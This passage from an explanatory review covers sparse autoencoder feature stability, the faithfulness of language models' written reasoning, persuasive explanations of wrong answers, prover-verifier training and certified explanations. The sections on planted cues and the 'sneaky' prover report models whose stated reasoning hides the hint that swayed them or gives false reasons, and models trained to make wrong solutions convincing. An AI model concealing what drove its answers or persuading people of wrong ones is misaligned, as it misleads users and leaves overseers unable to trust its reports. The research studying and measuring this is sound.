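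Suppose a language model reads "The new bridge is taller than the old one", and at "taller" one of its layers produces h = (1.2, 1.7). The dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). (A real layer has hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a real dictionary has thousands of features.) The encoder takes the dot product of h with each direction and adds biases of −1.5, −2 and −0.08, which gives −0.3, −0.3 and 2. ReLU turns the negative numbers into zero, so only the third feature is active. The reconstruction is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), with a squared error of 0.01.

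If α is 0.02, the penalty for using one feature is 0.04 and the loss is 0.05. The first two features could rebuild h exactly with values of 1.2 and 1.7, but their penalty, and therefore the loss, would be 0.058. If α is 0.01, the exact description has the lower loss, 0.029 compared with 0.030. The size of α therefore determines whether the loss is lower with one feature and a small reconstruction error or with two features and no error.

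To name a feature, researchers run the language model over a large body of text, collect the passages in which the feature is most active, and ask another language model what they have in common. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) labelled features of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, this way in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. One label was "comparative adjectives and adverbs", often followed by "than" or "as". Researchers score a label by how well a language model can use it to predict where the feature will be active in new text.

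A high label score does not show that the network uses the feature. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of the language model GPT-2 that had random weights and had learned nothing, yet some of the features still received high label scores. A label can also be too broad. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) used a language model to write new passages resembling a feature's examples, and found features that looked interpretable but often stayed inactive on them. For example, a feature called "comparatives" may be active only on comparatives and still miss many of them. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared features of image models with concepts that people had marked, and found that dictionaries with more features can match those concepts less well.

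### What a single word can change

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much a sparse autoencoder's description of a text changes when one word or word fragment changes. In their main test, only 20% to 30% of the most active features remained among the most active after deliberately chosen replacements. Such replacements could also switch off about 90% of the individual features selected for the test.

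The language model's own activations seemed to change much less. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read one broad property of each text, such as positive sentiment, from the activations. After the replacements, these classifiers missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often. The researchers tested only one property per dataset, so finer meanings may have shifted, but the result suggests that much of the instability came from the SAE.

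Ordinary synonyms changed the features less. After a one-word substitution, 66% to 73% of the most active features remained, and none of the individual features that Li and colleagues had selected switched on or off. Since they had selected the most and least active features, a summary that names only the strongest ones may stay fairly stable when the text is reworded, but a longer list will change more often.

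### Whether another training run finds the same features

An SAE starts from random weights, so a different seed can lead to a different dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on the language model Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. They used a smaller dictionary and a looser test, which counted two features as the same if their directions roughly agreed.

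The features that did not reappear were usually rare and related to surface details such as punctuation or word fragments. Removing them hardly affected the reconstruction. These features were more reproducible as a group than individually, because different runs used different directions to cover much the same region of activation space. Dividing one effect between the payslip and the tax return posed a similar problem.

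Good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE's features will reappear in another SAE. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on between 5 million and 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference. But for one type of SAE, the share of features that strictly matched the reference was 2% with 5 million tokens, 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. In one weakly matched pair, one feature's label concerned the word "average" and the other's mathematical formatting.

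Features with similar directions may do different things. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Karl Li (2026) removed a feature from an image network, separately removed its closest counterpart found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with another seed, and compared the effects on the network's output. The effects were nearly the same for 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs in three settings. In the first setting, 208 of the 512 pairs whose directions agreed well still failed this test. Comparing what the two features add at their own layer takes less computation, and it gave the wrong answer for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

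### How many features to keep active

Keeping fewer features active shortens the description of each input. Gerasimov and colleagues measured how this affects reconstruction and agreement between seeds. All the SAEs in the table have 16,384 features and use the same layer of GPT-2. "Nearly every run" means at least 95% of the other runs, and "almost no run" means at most 5%. The JumpReLU variant learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

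| Type of SAE | Active features | Variation reconstructed | Features found in nearly every run | Features found in almost no run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 48 | 88.2% | 56.0% | 8.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

With TopK, the shorter descriptions were more reproducible but less complete. This does not contradict the theorem that sparse algorithms cannot be stable, which concerns a worst case with duplicate features. The type of SAE mattered as much as the number of active features. JumpReLU reconstructed as much as the largest TopK version and had far fewer unstable features, although it kept 13 more features active.

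Rewording a text also changes which features are active. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) paraphrased texts and checked whether the features active on the original were still active. For rare features in GPT-2, 64.5% were still active with k = 32 features kept, 59.1% with k = 64 and 49.7% with k = 128, while reconstruction improved. The size of the dictionary made little difference. As with a list of top three reasons, stability depends on the gap between the last feature kept and the first one dropped. These two were almost tied for 10% of texts with k = 32 and for 54% with k = 128. In one case, a paraphrase that kept the meaning moved a feature from 128th place, the last one kept, to 155th.

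There is less evidence on labels. In one comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, a stronger penalty reduced the average number of active features from about 1,290 to 914. The label score rose from 0.712 to 0.734, while the measure of how well the reconstruction preserved the model's predictions fell from 0.995 to 0.993. But with the least training data, the label score fell slightly. Both SAEs had far too many active features for anyone to read.

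An SAE that keeps too few features active can learn the wrong dictionary. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) used artificial data with known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE that kept 11 active recovered the known features exactly. One that kept 18 still learned many of them correctly, but one that kept 5 blended features that tend to occur together, and did so throughout its dictionary. Such blends might well reappear with every seed, since the correlations are in the data. Agreement between runs is therefore not a safe guide to how many features to keep active.

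### Steadier features and their price

Huang and colleagues tried to widen the gap at the cutoff directly, but this quadrupled the reconstruction error, left a quarter of the dictionary unused and made rare features less stable. A more targeted penalty worked better. It compares each text with a paraphrase during training and pushes the original's active features above their closest competitors. On new texts, the share of rare features that survived paraphrasing rose from 46.7% to 55.5%, and reconstruction error rose by only 1%. The gain was much smaller on the language model Qwen 2.5, and there was none on Gemma 2 9B.

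Gerasimov and colleagues made features more reproducible by pooling the dictionaries of several SAEs, removing near-duplicates and keeping the features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. However, the method requires training several SAEs, and the further training made some features less reproducible again. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) instead constrains the weights during training.

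None of these repairs checks whether a feature's label is accurate. Pooling favours features that other SAEs also find, and the paraphrase penalty favours features that stay active when the wording changes. A feature labelled "comparatives" could meet both criteria and still miss half the comparatives in a text, so the label would need a separate test on passages that contain comparatives.

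## Written explanations: fluency, persuasion and faithfulness

A language model can write a paragraph explaining why it gave an answer. It generates this explanation the same way it generated the answer, and nothing in that process forces the text to describe the computation behind the answer. An attribution, by contrast, comes from a calculation that an auditor can repeat.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, point out that a written explanation can mention background knowledge that the model used but that appears nowhere in the input. An attribution for Mr Smith can only divide credit among the entries in his file, while a paragraph could explain why lenders worry about people who change jobs. But a paragraph can also mention things the model never used, as the one in his refusal letter did when it mentioned the sum he requested.

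Sun warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) that a plausible explanation is not necessarily faithful. Plausibility is an especially poor guide to faithfulness in written explanations, because language models write fluently whether or not the content is right, whereas a speckled saliency map at least looks doubtful.

### Reasons before and after the answer

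A model that explains itself after answering cannot have used the explanation to reach the answer. Reasoning written before the answer, known as a chain of thought, can affect the result because it becomes part of the model's input. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that Lanham and colleagues tested this on Claude models by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes, and that the effect on the answers varied substantially from task to task.

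A language model's written reasoning can determine its answer and still omit what shaped that reasoning. Suppose Mr Smith's postcode leads a model to emphasise his low income and omit his years in the job. The written reasons lead the model to refuse his application, but they don't mention the postcode, and the model would have written different reasons if the postcode had been different.

Siegel and colleagues inserted a random adjective or adverb into a model's input to test whether its explanations mention the words that affect its predictions. In one example, Llama 2 70B read that four horses were pulling a carriage and had to judge the statement "The horses are scrawny". When the researchers described the horses as "joyous", the model's prediction shifted strongly, and its new explanation was that joyous horses are not scrawny. That explanation passes the test because it mentions the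 inserted word, but an explanation that simply repeated the whole input would always pass too.

To close this loophole, the researchers measured how far each word moved the prediction, using

TVD = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

where P and Q are the probabilities of each possible answer x before and after the insertion. With two possible answers, a shift from 1% to 49% counts as 0.48 and a shift from 49% to 51% as 0.02, although only the smaller shift changes the answer. They then calculated the correlation between a word's effect and whether the explanation mentioned it.

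The correction changed the ranking of the tasks. Llama 2 70B's explanations of its answers to common-sense questions omitted 24% of the words that had changed its answer, compared with 29% for pairs of sentences like the one about the horses. But the correlation was only 0.08 for the common-sense questions and 0.41 for the sentence pairs. The common-sense explanations were wordy and repeated much of the question, so they mentioned influential and irrelevant words about equally often. A short text explanation can therefore be more informative than a long one if it leaves out irrelevant words.

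Neither explaining first nor answering first was reliably more faithful. Explaining first lowered the correlation from 0.41 to 0.30 for the sentence pairs, but raised it from 0.17 to 0.24 on the task of identifying which of two sentences defied common sense. Llama 2 is an old model, and newer ones write much longer reasoning before they answer.

### Planting a cue

Researchers can't directly observe the true reasons for a language model's answer, but they can add a known influence to the question and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023, adding hints such as a suggested answer to questions. The hints swayed models whose explanations never mentioned them.

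In an example from Chua and Evans (2025), *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful*, a model was asked which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders and correctly chose the Mississippian. When the question began with a note that a Stanford professor favoured the Hohokam, the model switched to that answer. In one response it wrote that it should respect the professor's choice. In another it left out the professor and stated, wrongly, that the Hohokam were associated with temple mounds. The second response is tidier and more plausible, but it omits the only reason for the switch.

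Chua and Evans compared ordinary chatbots with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. When a professor's opinion in the prompt changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described that influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for its ordinary counterpart. Two other reasoning models did so 47% and 68% of the time. But when a user asked "Are you sure?" and the model changed its answer, hardly any response from any model gave the question as the reason. Chua and Evans also had GPT-4o score responses, as a stand-in for the reward models used in training. It gave higher scores to responses that didn't mention the cue in the prompt, which suggests that rewarding clean-looking reasoning can make it less informative.

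Later in 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint and reported less encouraging results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Young gave versions of the same six hints to 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 exam questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 70% of these. The rate for individual models ranged from 40% to 90% and had no clear relation to model size. The table covers the five hints that consisted of text.

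| Hint in favour of a wrong answer | Answers changed | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata list it as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone found it through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

These percentages depend heavily on how the hints are worded and how the reasoning is judged. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 75%, nearly twice that of Chen and colleagues, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. A second way of judging, which first searched for telltale words, raised the rate for the professor's hint from 54% to 97%. Presumably the reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor but often did not give the professor's opinion as the reason for the answer.

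Most people read the final answer rather than the reasoning. In a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but a short answer omits most of the reasoning anyway, whether or not it is embarrassing. Either way, the answer is easier to read but often omits an influence that the reasoning usually records.

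### Leaving something out

An omitted hint does not prove that the rest of the explanation is false. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability*, argue that the planted-cue test treats incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A network computes along many paths at once, so putting its computation into linear prose inevitably loses something. Many explanations that failed the planted-cue test passed other tests of faithfulness, and for some models over half did. Giving models more computation for answering also made them mention hints much more often.

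*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* offers another reason for omissions. Sentences in a chain of thought usually help the model reach its answer, but mentioning the hint may not, which would explain why the model leaves it out. On this account, many explanations that omit a hint are real reasoning that the hint has biased, rather than stories made up afterwards.

These are good objections to treating every omission as deception. They apply less well to the temple-mound case, where the hint decided the answer and the stated reason was false. They would not help Mr Smith either, because if his postcode changed the decision, a letter that discussed only his income would leave out the one factor he might challenge in court.

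Tests that plant a cue in the question introduce an artificial influence on the model's answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on questions without such cues, though less often in models that think at length before answering.

### Rewording the cue and repeating the question

A stable explanation should include an influence regardless of how it reaches the model. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this on 15 recent open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. The models answered questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each model also received evidence of the user's leanings, either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails or browser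 history. This evidence appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a software tool, such as one that fetches emails. The researchers checked whether the answer took the user's side and whether the reasoning included a decision to do so.

The hidden influence can be written as

U = F × (1 − R),

where F is the share of answers that follow the user's preference, and R is the share of those answers whose reasoning records the decision to follow it. If half the answers follow the preference and 60% of these record the decision, U is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20% of all answers.

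In all 15 models, R was higher for summaries than for raw material. It was also higher for the user's message than for a tool's result, even when the text was identical. Averaged over summaries and raw material, moving the text from the message to the tool result lowered R by 0.08 to 0.77, depending on the model. The models could usually tell which way the raw material pointed, and R was still 0.13 to 0.14 higher for summaries after an adjustment for clarity. The exact rates depended on which language model judged the reasoning, but a second judge confirmed the main pattern.

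Telling the models to attribute every relevant fact to its source narrowed the gap in hidden influence between messages and tools in seven models but widened it in four. In the three Qwen models, the gap shrank mostly because hidden influence from the user's message rose, so the explanations were more consistent but worse. More reasoning effort reduced hidden influence in both GPT-OSS models but made little difference in DeepSeek V4 Pro.

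Asking the same question again is a simpler test of stability, but within one conversation the model's input includes its earlier answer, and the model may repeat it for that reason alone. Chua and Evans presented an answer that the model would not normally give as its own earlier answer, then asked it to reconsider. When the three reasoning models kept the planted answer, they acknowledged its influence only 10%, 6% and 0% of the time. In Young's study, the hint that models acknowledged least was also a supposed earlier answer. An auditor who wants independent accounts therefore has to start a new conversation each time.

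Even independent explanations can agree and be wrong, like the attributions for the bank with the hidden postcode rule. Written explanations can agree because the model repeats a pattern from its training data. If the refusal letters in that data nearly always give income as the reason, the model may give it too, however the auditor rephrases the question. Siegel and colleagues note that some researchers go further and maintain that many supposed tests of faithfulness really measure whether a model is consistent with itself.

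Disagreement between accounts does not prove that any of them is unfaithful either, since Mr Smith's refusal had three true counterfactuals. To find out whether the postcode matters, the auditor has to change it and see whether the decision changes. Having the model write the letter several times is still useful because it shows whether one letter is typical.

### Good explanations for wrong answers

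Many readers care more about whether a model's answer is right than about how the model reached it. A persuasive explanation can harm these readers even if nobody has touched the model. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) studied an attacker who can rewrite the explanation but not the answer, for example by tampering with the software between the model and its user. The study used paragraphs from a language model, whereas Lakkaraju and Bastani had misled law students with rule lists.

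The 205 participants came from an American university and an online work platform. Each saw 40 exam questions with an AI's answer and an explanation of two to five sentences. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said whether the main reason for their rating was the explanation, their own knowledge, their general trust in AI or something else.

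The explanations varied in four ways:

- **Reasoning:** a counterfactual, a list of influential features, an analogy, a step-by-step account, a statement of uncertainty, a reframing of the question, or a plain reason.
- **Evidence:** citations and statistics, equations and proofs, or nothing beyond the model's own say-so.
- **Tone:** flattering, empathetic or neutral.
- **Format:** plain text, or text with visual emphasis such as highlights and tables.

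Fan and colleagues define the trust miscalibration gap for a question q and a style of explanation s as

ΔT(q, s) = average trust in the wrong answer, explained in style s − average trust in the right answer.

A gap of zero means people trusted the wrong answer as much as the right one, and a positive gap means they trusted the wrong answer more. A well-informed reader would have a large negative gap.

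The paper's headline result is that trust was almost the same for wrong answers (4.53) as for right ones (4.59) among the ratings that participants said they had based on the explanation, about 65% of the total. When participants relied on their own knowledge, they gave wrong answers 4.47 and right ones 5.76. Leaving out those ratings may make the attack look more effective than it was, because someone who saw through a bad explanation could have credited their own knowledge, which would exclude their rating. Across all ratings, right answers scored about 0.37 points higher on the seven-point scale, which is still a small difference between right and wrong answers.

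The subject made a large difference.

| Subject | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

People trusted wrong answers much less than right ones on easy questions (3.69 against 4.98), but slightly more than right ones on hard questions. So persuasion worked best where readers were least able to check the answer themselves.

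The most effective explanations resembled a sober expert's. Citations and statistics raised trust in nearly every subject, and a neutral tone worked better than flattery or empathy in most. The top-ranked combination, with a gap of +0.91, used step-by-step reasoning, citations, a neutral tone and visual emphasis. All ten of the least effective combinations used equations or proofs, but so did five of the ten most effective. The exact order at either end of the ranking is probably partly luck, because the 6,150 ratings of wrong answers covered 126 combinations, or about 49 ratings each if spread evenly.

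People aged 18 to 24 hardly distinguished wrong answers from right ones, with a gap of −0.14, while those over 65 had a gap of −1.07, although there were few of them. The gap was −0.19 for participants with at most some college education and between −0.5 and −0.6 for those with degrees. People who had trusted AI strongly before the study had a gap of −1.17, so they told right answers from wrong ones better than most, but their trust rating for wrong answers was 4.61, the highest of any group. Whether they count as vulnerable depends on whether one looks at the gap or at their trust in wrong answers.

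The study is good evidence that style affects trust, because the survey assigned the styles at random. But it does not isolate the effect of legibility, because Fan and colleagues did not vary how easy the explanations were to read, and their main comparison changed the answer from right to wrong along with the explanation. Their comparison of formats comes closest to testing legibility. Visual emphasis made little difference to trust in most subjects but raised it in mathematics and logic, where Fan and colleagues think it made the argument easier to follow. To isolate the effect of legibility, researchers would have to give readers either an easy or a difficult explanation of the same wrong answer, with the same claims and evidence in both, and count how many readers of each caught the error.

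### Training a model to write solutions that people can check

If persuasive writing can hide errors, a developer might train a model to write so that errors are easy to spot. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They use "legibility" to mean that people accept correct solutions and are not fooled by similar-looking wrong ones, which is more demanding than being easy to read.

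A model rewarded only for correct final answers became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. As this training went on, people who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

Their alternative is a game between a large model, the prover, which writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, which scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The prover plays two roles. In the helpful role it tries to write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role it tries to write wrong ones that do. Ideally the verifier would accept everything the helpful prover writes, all of it correct, and reject every wrong solution that any similar prover could produce. Kirchner and colleagues prove that the game reaches a stable outcome exactly when both conditions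 hold, if the prover can be any function at all. Real networks offer no such guarantee, so the researchers trained the two models in turns:

1. They collected correct and incorrect solutions and trained the verifier to score the correct ones higher.
2. They trained the prover in both roles against this verifier, using a separate set of problems.
3. They added the prover's new solutions, including the deceptive ones, to the verifier's training data.
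4. They reset both models to their starting weights and began the next round with the harder data.

The prover gets a reward of −1 for any solution that scores below its batch average, whatever the answer. For a solution that scores above the average, the reward is its score minus the average if the answer suits the prover's role, and the negative of that amount if it does not. The table shows the rewards for four invented solutions.

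| Score minus average | Answer | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | Right | +2 | −2 |
| +1 | Wrong | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | Right | −1 | −1 |
| −2 | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover therefore gains nothing from a correct solution that the verifier cannot follow. A version of the reward that prioritized playing the right role over convincing the verifier worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that under this version the two roles developed obviously different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

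Over the rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the untrained model's, and many more of them were correct. The small verifier was evidently a useful substitute for a hurried person. The verifier also became harder to fool, and the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that convinced it.

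But the wrong solutions that got through became subtler, and people caught fewer of them in later rounds. That finding comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. If it holds, the same training produces a helpful model whose work is easier to check and a deceptive one whose errors are harder to spot. A firm would want to deploy only the helpful model, but both are the same network with different instructions.

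The results depended on the verifier's size relative to the prover. Training went similarly when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to check. Better settings might have helped at both extremes.

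Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy lost in making solutions checkable a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct.

### Avoiding the loss of accuracy

Kim and Lee split the prover's job between two models. They train a "solver" only to produce correct answers, then freeze it. A "translator" rewrites each solution in a form that the verifier can check, and earns a reward only if it keeps the solver's answer. When that answer is wrong, the translator is penalized for making it convincing.

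On 1,024 school mathematics test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%. An ordinary prover-verifier game with the same models reached only 22.3%, though Kim and Lee acknowledge that it might have done better if the prover had been able to reason before writing its proof. They observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, but they used small, old models and did not test the solutions on people. The loss of accuracy may therefore be avoidable, but it is unknown whether people can check the translated solutions as well as they can check Kirchner's.

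The translation is also not meant to explain how the solver reached its answer. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends in the same answer as the solver's, and 99.8% did. By this definition, the translator could supply a sound proof even if the solver had guessed. This hardly matters for a mathematics problem, because a valid proof establishes the answer however the model found it. Kirchner and colleagues make the same distinction. Their training helps people judge whether a solution is correct but does not address how the model reasoned.

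Mr Smith needs to know which facts led the bank to refuse him, and a well-argued case for refusing him would not tell him that. Prover-verifier training could in principle reward accurate accounts of a decision, but it needs an answer key, and nobody has one for most decisions by a language model. Planted cues might provide a partial key, since the researchers know which cue changed the answer. A verifier trained on such cases would learn to check that explanations mention the kinds of influence researchers had thought to plant, but it could still miss other kinds.

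## Guarantees against manipulation and what they cost

A guarantee covers every attack of a stated type, including attacks nobody has tried yet, whereas a defence that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one. The guarantee doesn't extend to other types of attack. For example, a guarantee against someone who retouches a photograph doesn't protect against manipulation by the firm that trained the network.

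### Voting on each pixel

Randomised smoothing was first used to protect predictions, but it also works for saliency maps. The method adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation s to many copies of a picture and computes a map for each copy. Each map then counts as one vote on whether a given pixel is important, for instance because its score is in the top half. SmoothGrad also uses noisy copies, but it averages the scores, and an average is harder to bound than a vote.

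Suppose a share p of the copies vote "important". If someone then alters the picture by a distance d, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but the old and new clouds still overlap. In the worst case the share falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The majority survives as long as this stays above one half, so the vote is safe within the radius

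R = s × Φ⁻¹(p).

If p is 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, and R is 0.64 for s = 0.5 and 1.28 for s = 1. Doubling the noise doubles the radius only if p stays the same, and p usually falls because noisier copies disagree more. If p drops to 0.74 at s = 1, the radius is again 0.64. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the first tight bound of this kind, for class predictions.

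*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) applied the vote to 12 attribution methods and five ImageNet classifiers. The resulting maps mark each pixel as certified important, certified unimportant or undecided. By default, a pixel is certified only if more than 75% of noisy copies agree at s = 0.15, which gives a radius of 0.10. The certification has 99.9% confidence, based on a sample of 100 copies.

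That radius is small. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, it covers a change of less than one brightness level in each of 1,000 pixels. The attack that moved bird prototypes from heads to stomachs changed pixels by up to 8 levels. Changing every colour value in a 224-by-224 photograph by 8 levels produces a distance of about 12, or 120 times the certified radius. The certificate therefore does not cover many alterations that people cannot see.

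The map also loses detail, because it shows only which group a pixel belongs to and not how important the pixel is. A larger radius leaves more pixels undecided. When Anani and colleagues computed maps at the level of individual pixels, most gradient-based methods had almost no certified pixels. Maps from the network's last layer, which are coarse and must be enlarged to fit the image, had many more.

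Some of the best-certified maps were useless. One test placed four pictures in a grid and measured how many of the certified important pixels fell in the correct picture. At the last layer of one network, plain gradients and guided backpropagation had very high certification rates but did no better than chance, because they produced nearly the same grid pattern for every picture. An owner who trained a network to always highlight the edge of the frame would presumably get high certification rates too.

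Two methods, LRP and RISE, combined certification with good localisation. RISE hides random parts of a picture and records which visible parts keep the score high. It used 6,000 masks per map, so certifying one picture with 100 noisy copies takes 600,000 runs of the network. Stricter votes need even more copies. When Anani and colleagues required 95% agreement, no method could certify anything, because even a unanimous vote of 100 copies establishes only about 93% agreement at the confidence level used.

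### Revealing a few more features

Another kind of certificate treats an explanation as the only part of the input that the classifier receives. In an example from *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a network recognised a loggerhead sea turtle from just the patches LIME selected, but classified the image as "coral reef" when three more patches were revealed.

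The strictest guarantee is that adding up to r features never changes the prediction. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023) provides this by replacing the classifier with an average of its outputs over copies of the input in which each feature is kept with probability λ. An added feature affects only the copies that keep it, so it can change each class's average by at most λ and the gap between two classes by at most 2λ. The gap is never more than 1, so the guarantee can cover at most 1/(2λ) features, which is one feature at λ = 0.5 and two at λ = 0.25. Covering more features requires hiding more of the input, which Jin and colleagues found made the classifiers significantly less accurate.

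They propose a weaker promise that leaves the classifier alone. It estimates the share of possible additions that keep the prediction, by trying N random ones. To be within ε of the true share with probability 1 − δ, it is enough that

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this takes 1,060 runs, regardless of how many features the input has. If the prediction stays the same in every run, about 90 runs are enough to conclude with 99% confidence that at most 5% of additions would change it.

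The relaxed guarantee, which Jin and colleagues call "soft" stability, protects well against accidents but much less well against someone who searches for a failure. With 49 of 196 patches visible, there are about 530,000 ways to reveal up to three more. An explanation that survives 99% of them still fails in about 5,300 cases, and random trials may miss them all.

Light smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, generally improved soft stability with little loss of accuracy. However, this smoothing changes the classifier, so the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier rather than the original.

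### Attacks that leave the explanation alone

An outsider may also want to reverse the usual attack by changing the prediction while keeping the explanation the same, so that the person reading the explanation sees nothing suspicious. Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, prove a guarantee against this for one type of system, an ensemble that runs a base model on many random subsets of k out of d features and takes a majority vote.

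Their score for feature i is

αᵢ = (1/d) × share of the subsets containing i that vote for the final answer.

A ten-word film review shows why tampering raises this score. Suppose the ensemble votes on all 45 pairs of words, with 26 votes for "positive" and 19 for "negative", and an attacker replaces one word. Only the nine votes on pairs containing that word can change. If four of them were already "negative", the attacker needs four more for a 23 to 22 majority. Eight of the nine votes involving the altered word, or 89%, are then "negative", compared with an average of 47% for the other words. It is therefore hard for the attacker to change the result without raising the altered word's rank.

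Wang and Jia turn this into a lower limit on how many altered words must appear among the e highest-scoring ones. The limit rises with e, so a stronger guarantee here requires a longer explanation. It falls as the attacker changes more words. In one experiment on film reviews with planted trigger words, their method's top five words included 89% of the triggers, compared with 49% for Shapley values. The comparison favors the new method because the researchers calculated Shapley values for the base model instead of the whole ensemble, which would have taken too much computation.

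Once the ensemble has voted, computing the scores and the certificate takes under half a second. Most of the computation goes into running the ensemble, since the certificates used 10,000 subsets per text, each with 80% of the words hidden. A firm that already runs such an ensemble for security can add the explanation with little extra computation, but a firm that runs an ordinary classifier would have to replace it.

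### Reasons that settle the decision

A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values fix the decision whatever values the other features take. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) also requires that removing any feature from the set would break this property, and proves that every decision has at least one such reason. Many decisions have a large number of them.

Guaranteeing that the listed features are sufficient for a decision can make an explanation long. Mr Smith's refusal had three true counterfactuals, each of which changed a single feature and got him the loan. If a set leaves out any of those features, changing that feature could reverse the refusal, so his only sufficient reason is his whole file.

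A small rule from *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) shows how an explanation's length depends on the strength of its guarantee. Restated as a bank's lending rule, it requires a tax return from self-employed applicants and an employer's letter from everyone else. An employee submits both documents and gets the loan. The table shows how many combinations of the remaining features would also have led to approval.

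| Features fixed | Combinations approved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| Letter | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Letter and employee status | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| Letter and tax return | 2 of 2 | 100% |

One feature is enough for a promise of 75%, but certainty takes two. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) defines the weaker promise in general. A set S is δ-relevant for an input x if

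P( f(y) = f(x) | y agrees with x on S ) ≥ δ,

where f is the model and y is a random input. For the employee, the letter alone is δ-relevant for any δ up to 0.75, provided that all combinations are equally likely. With δ = 1, every combination that can occur has to give the same answer.

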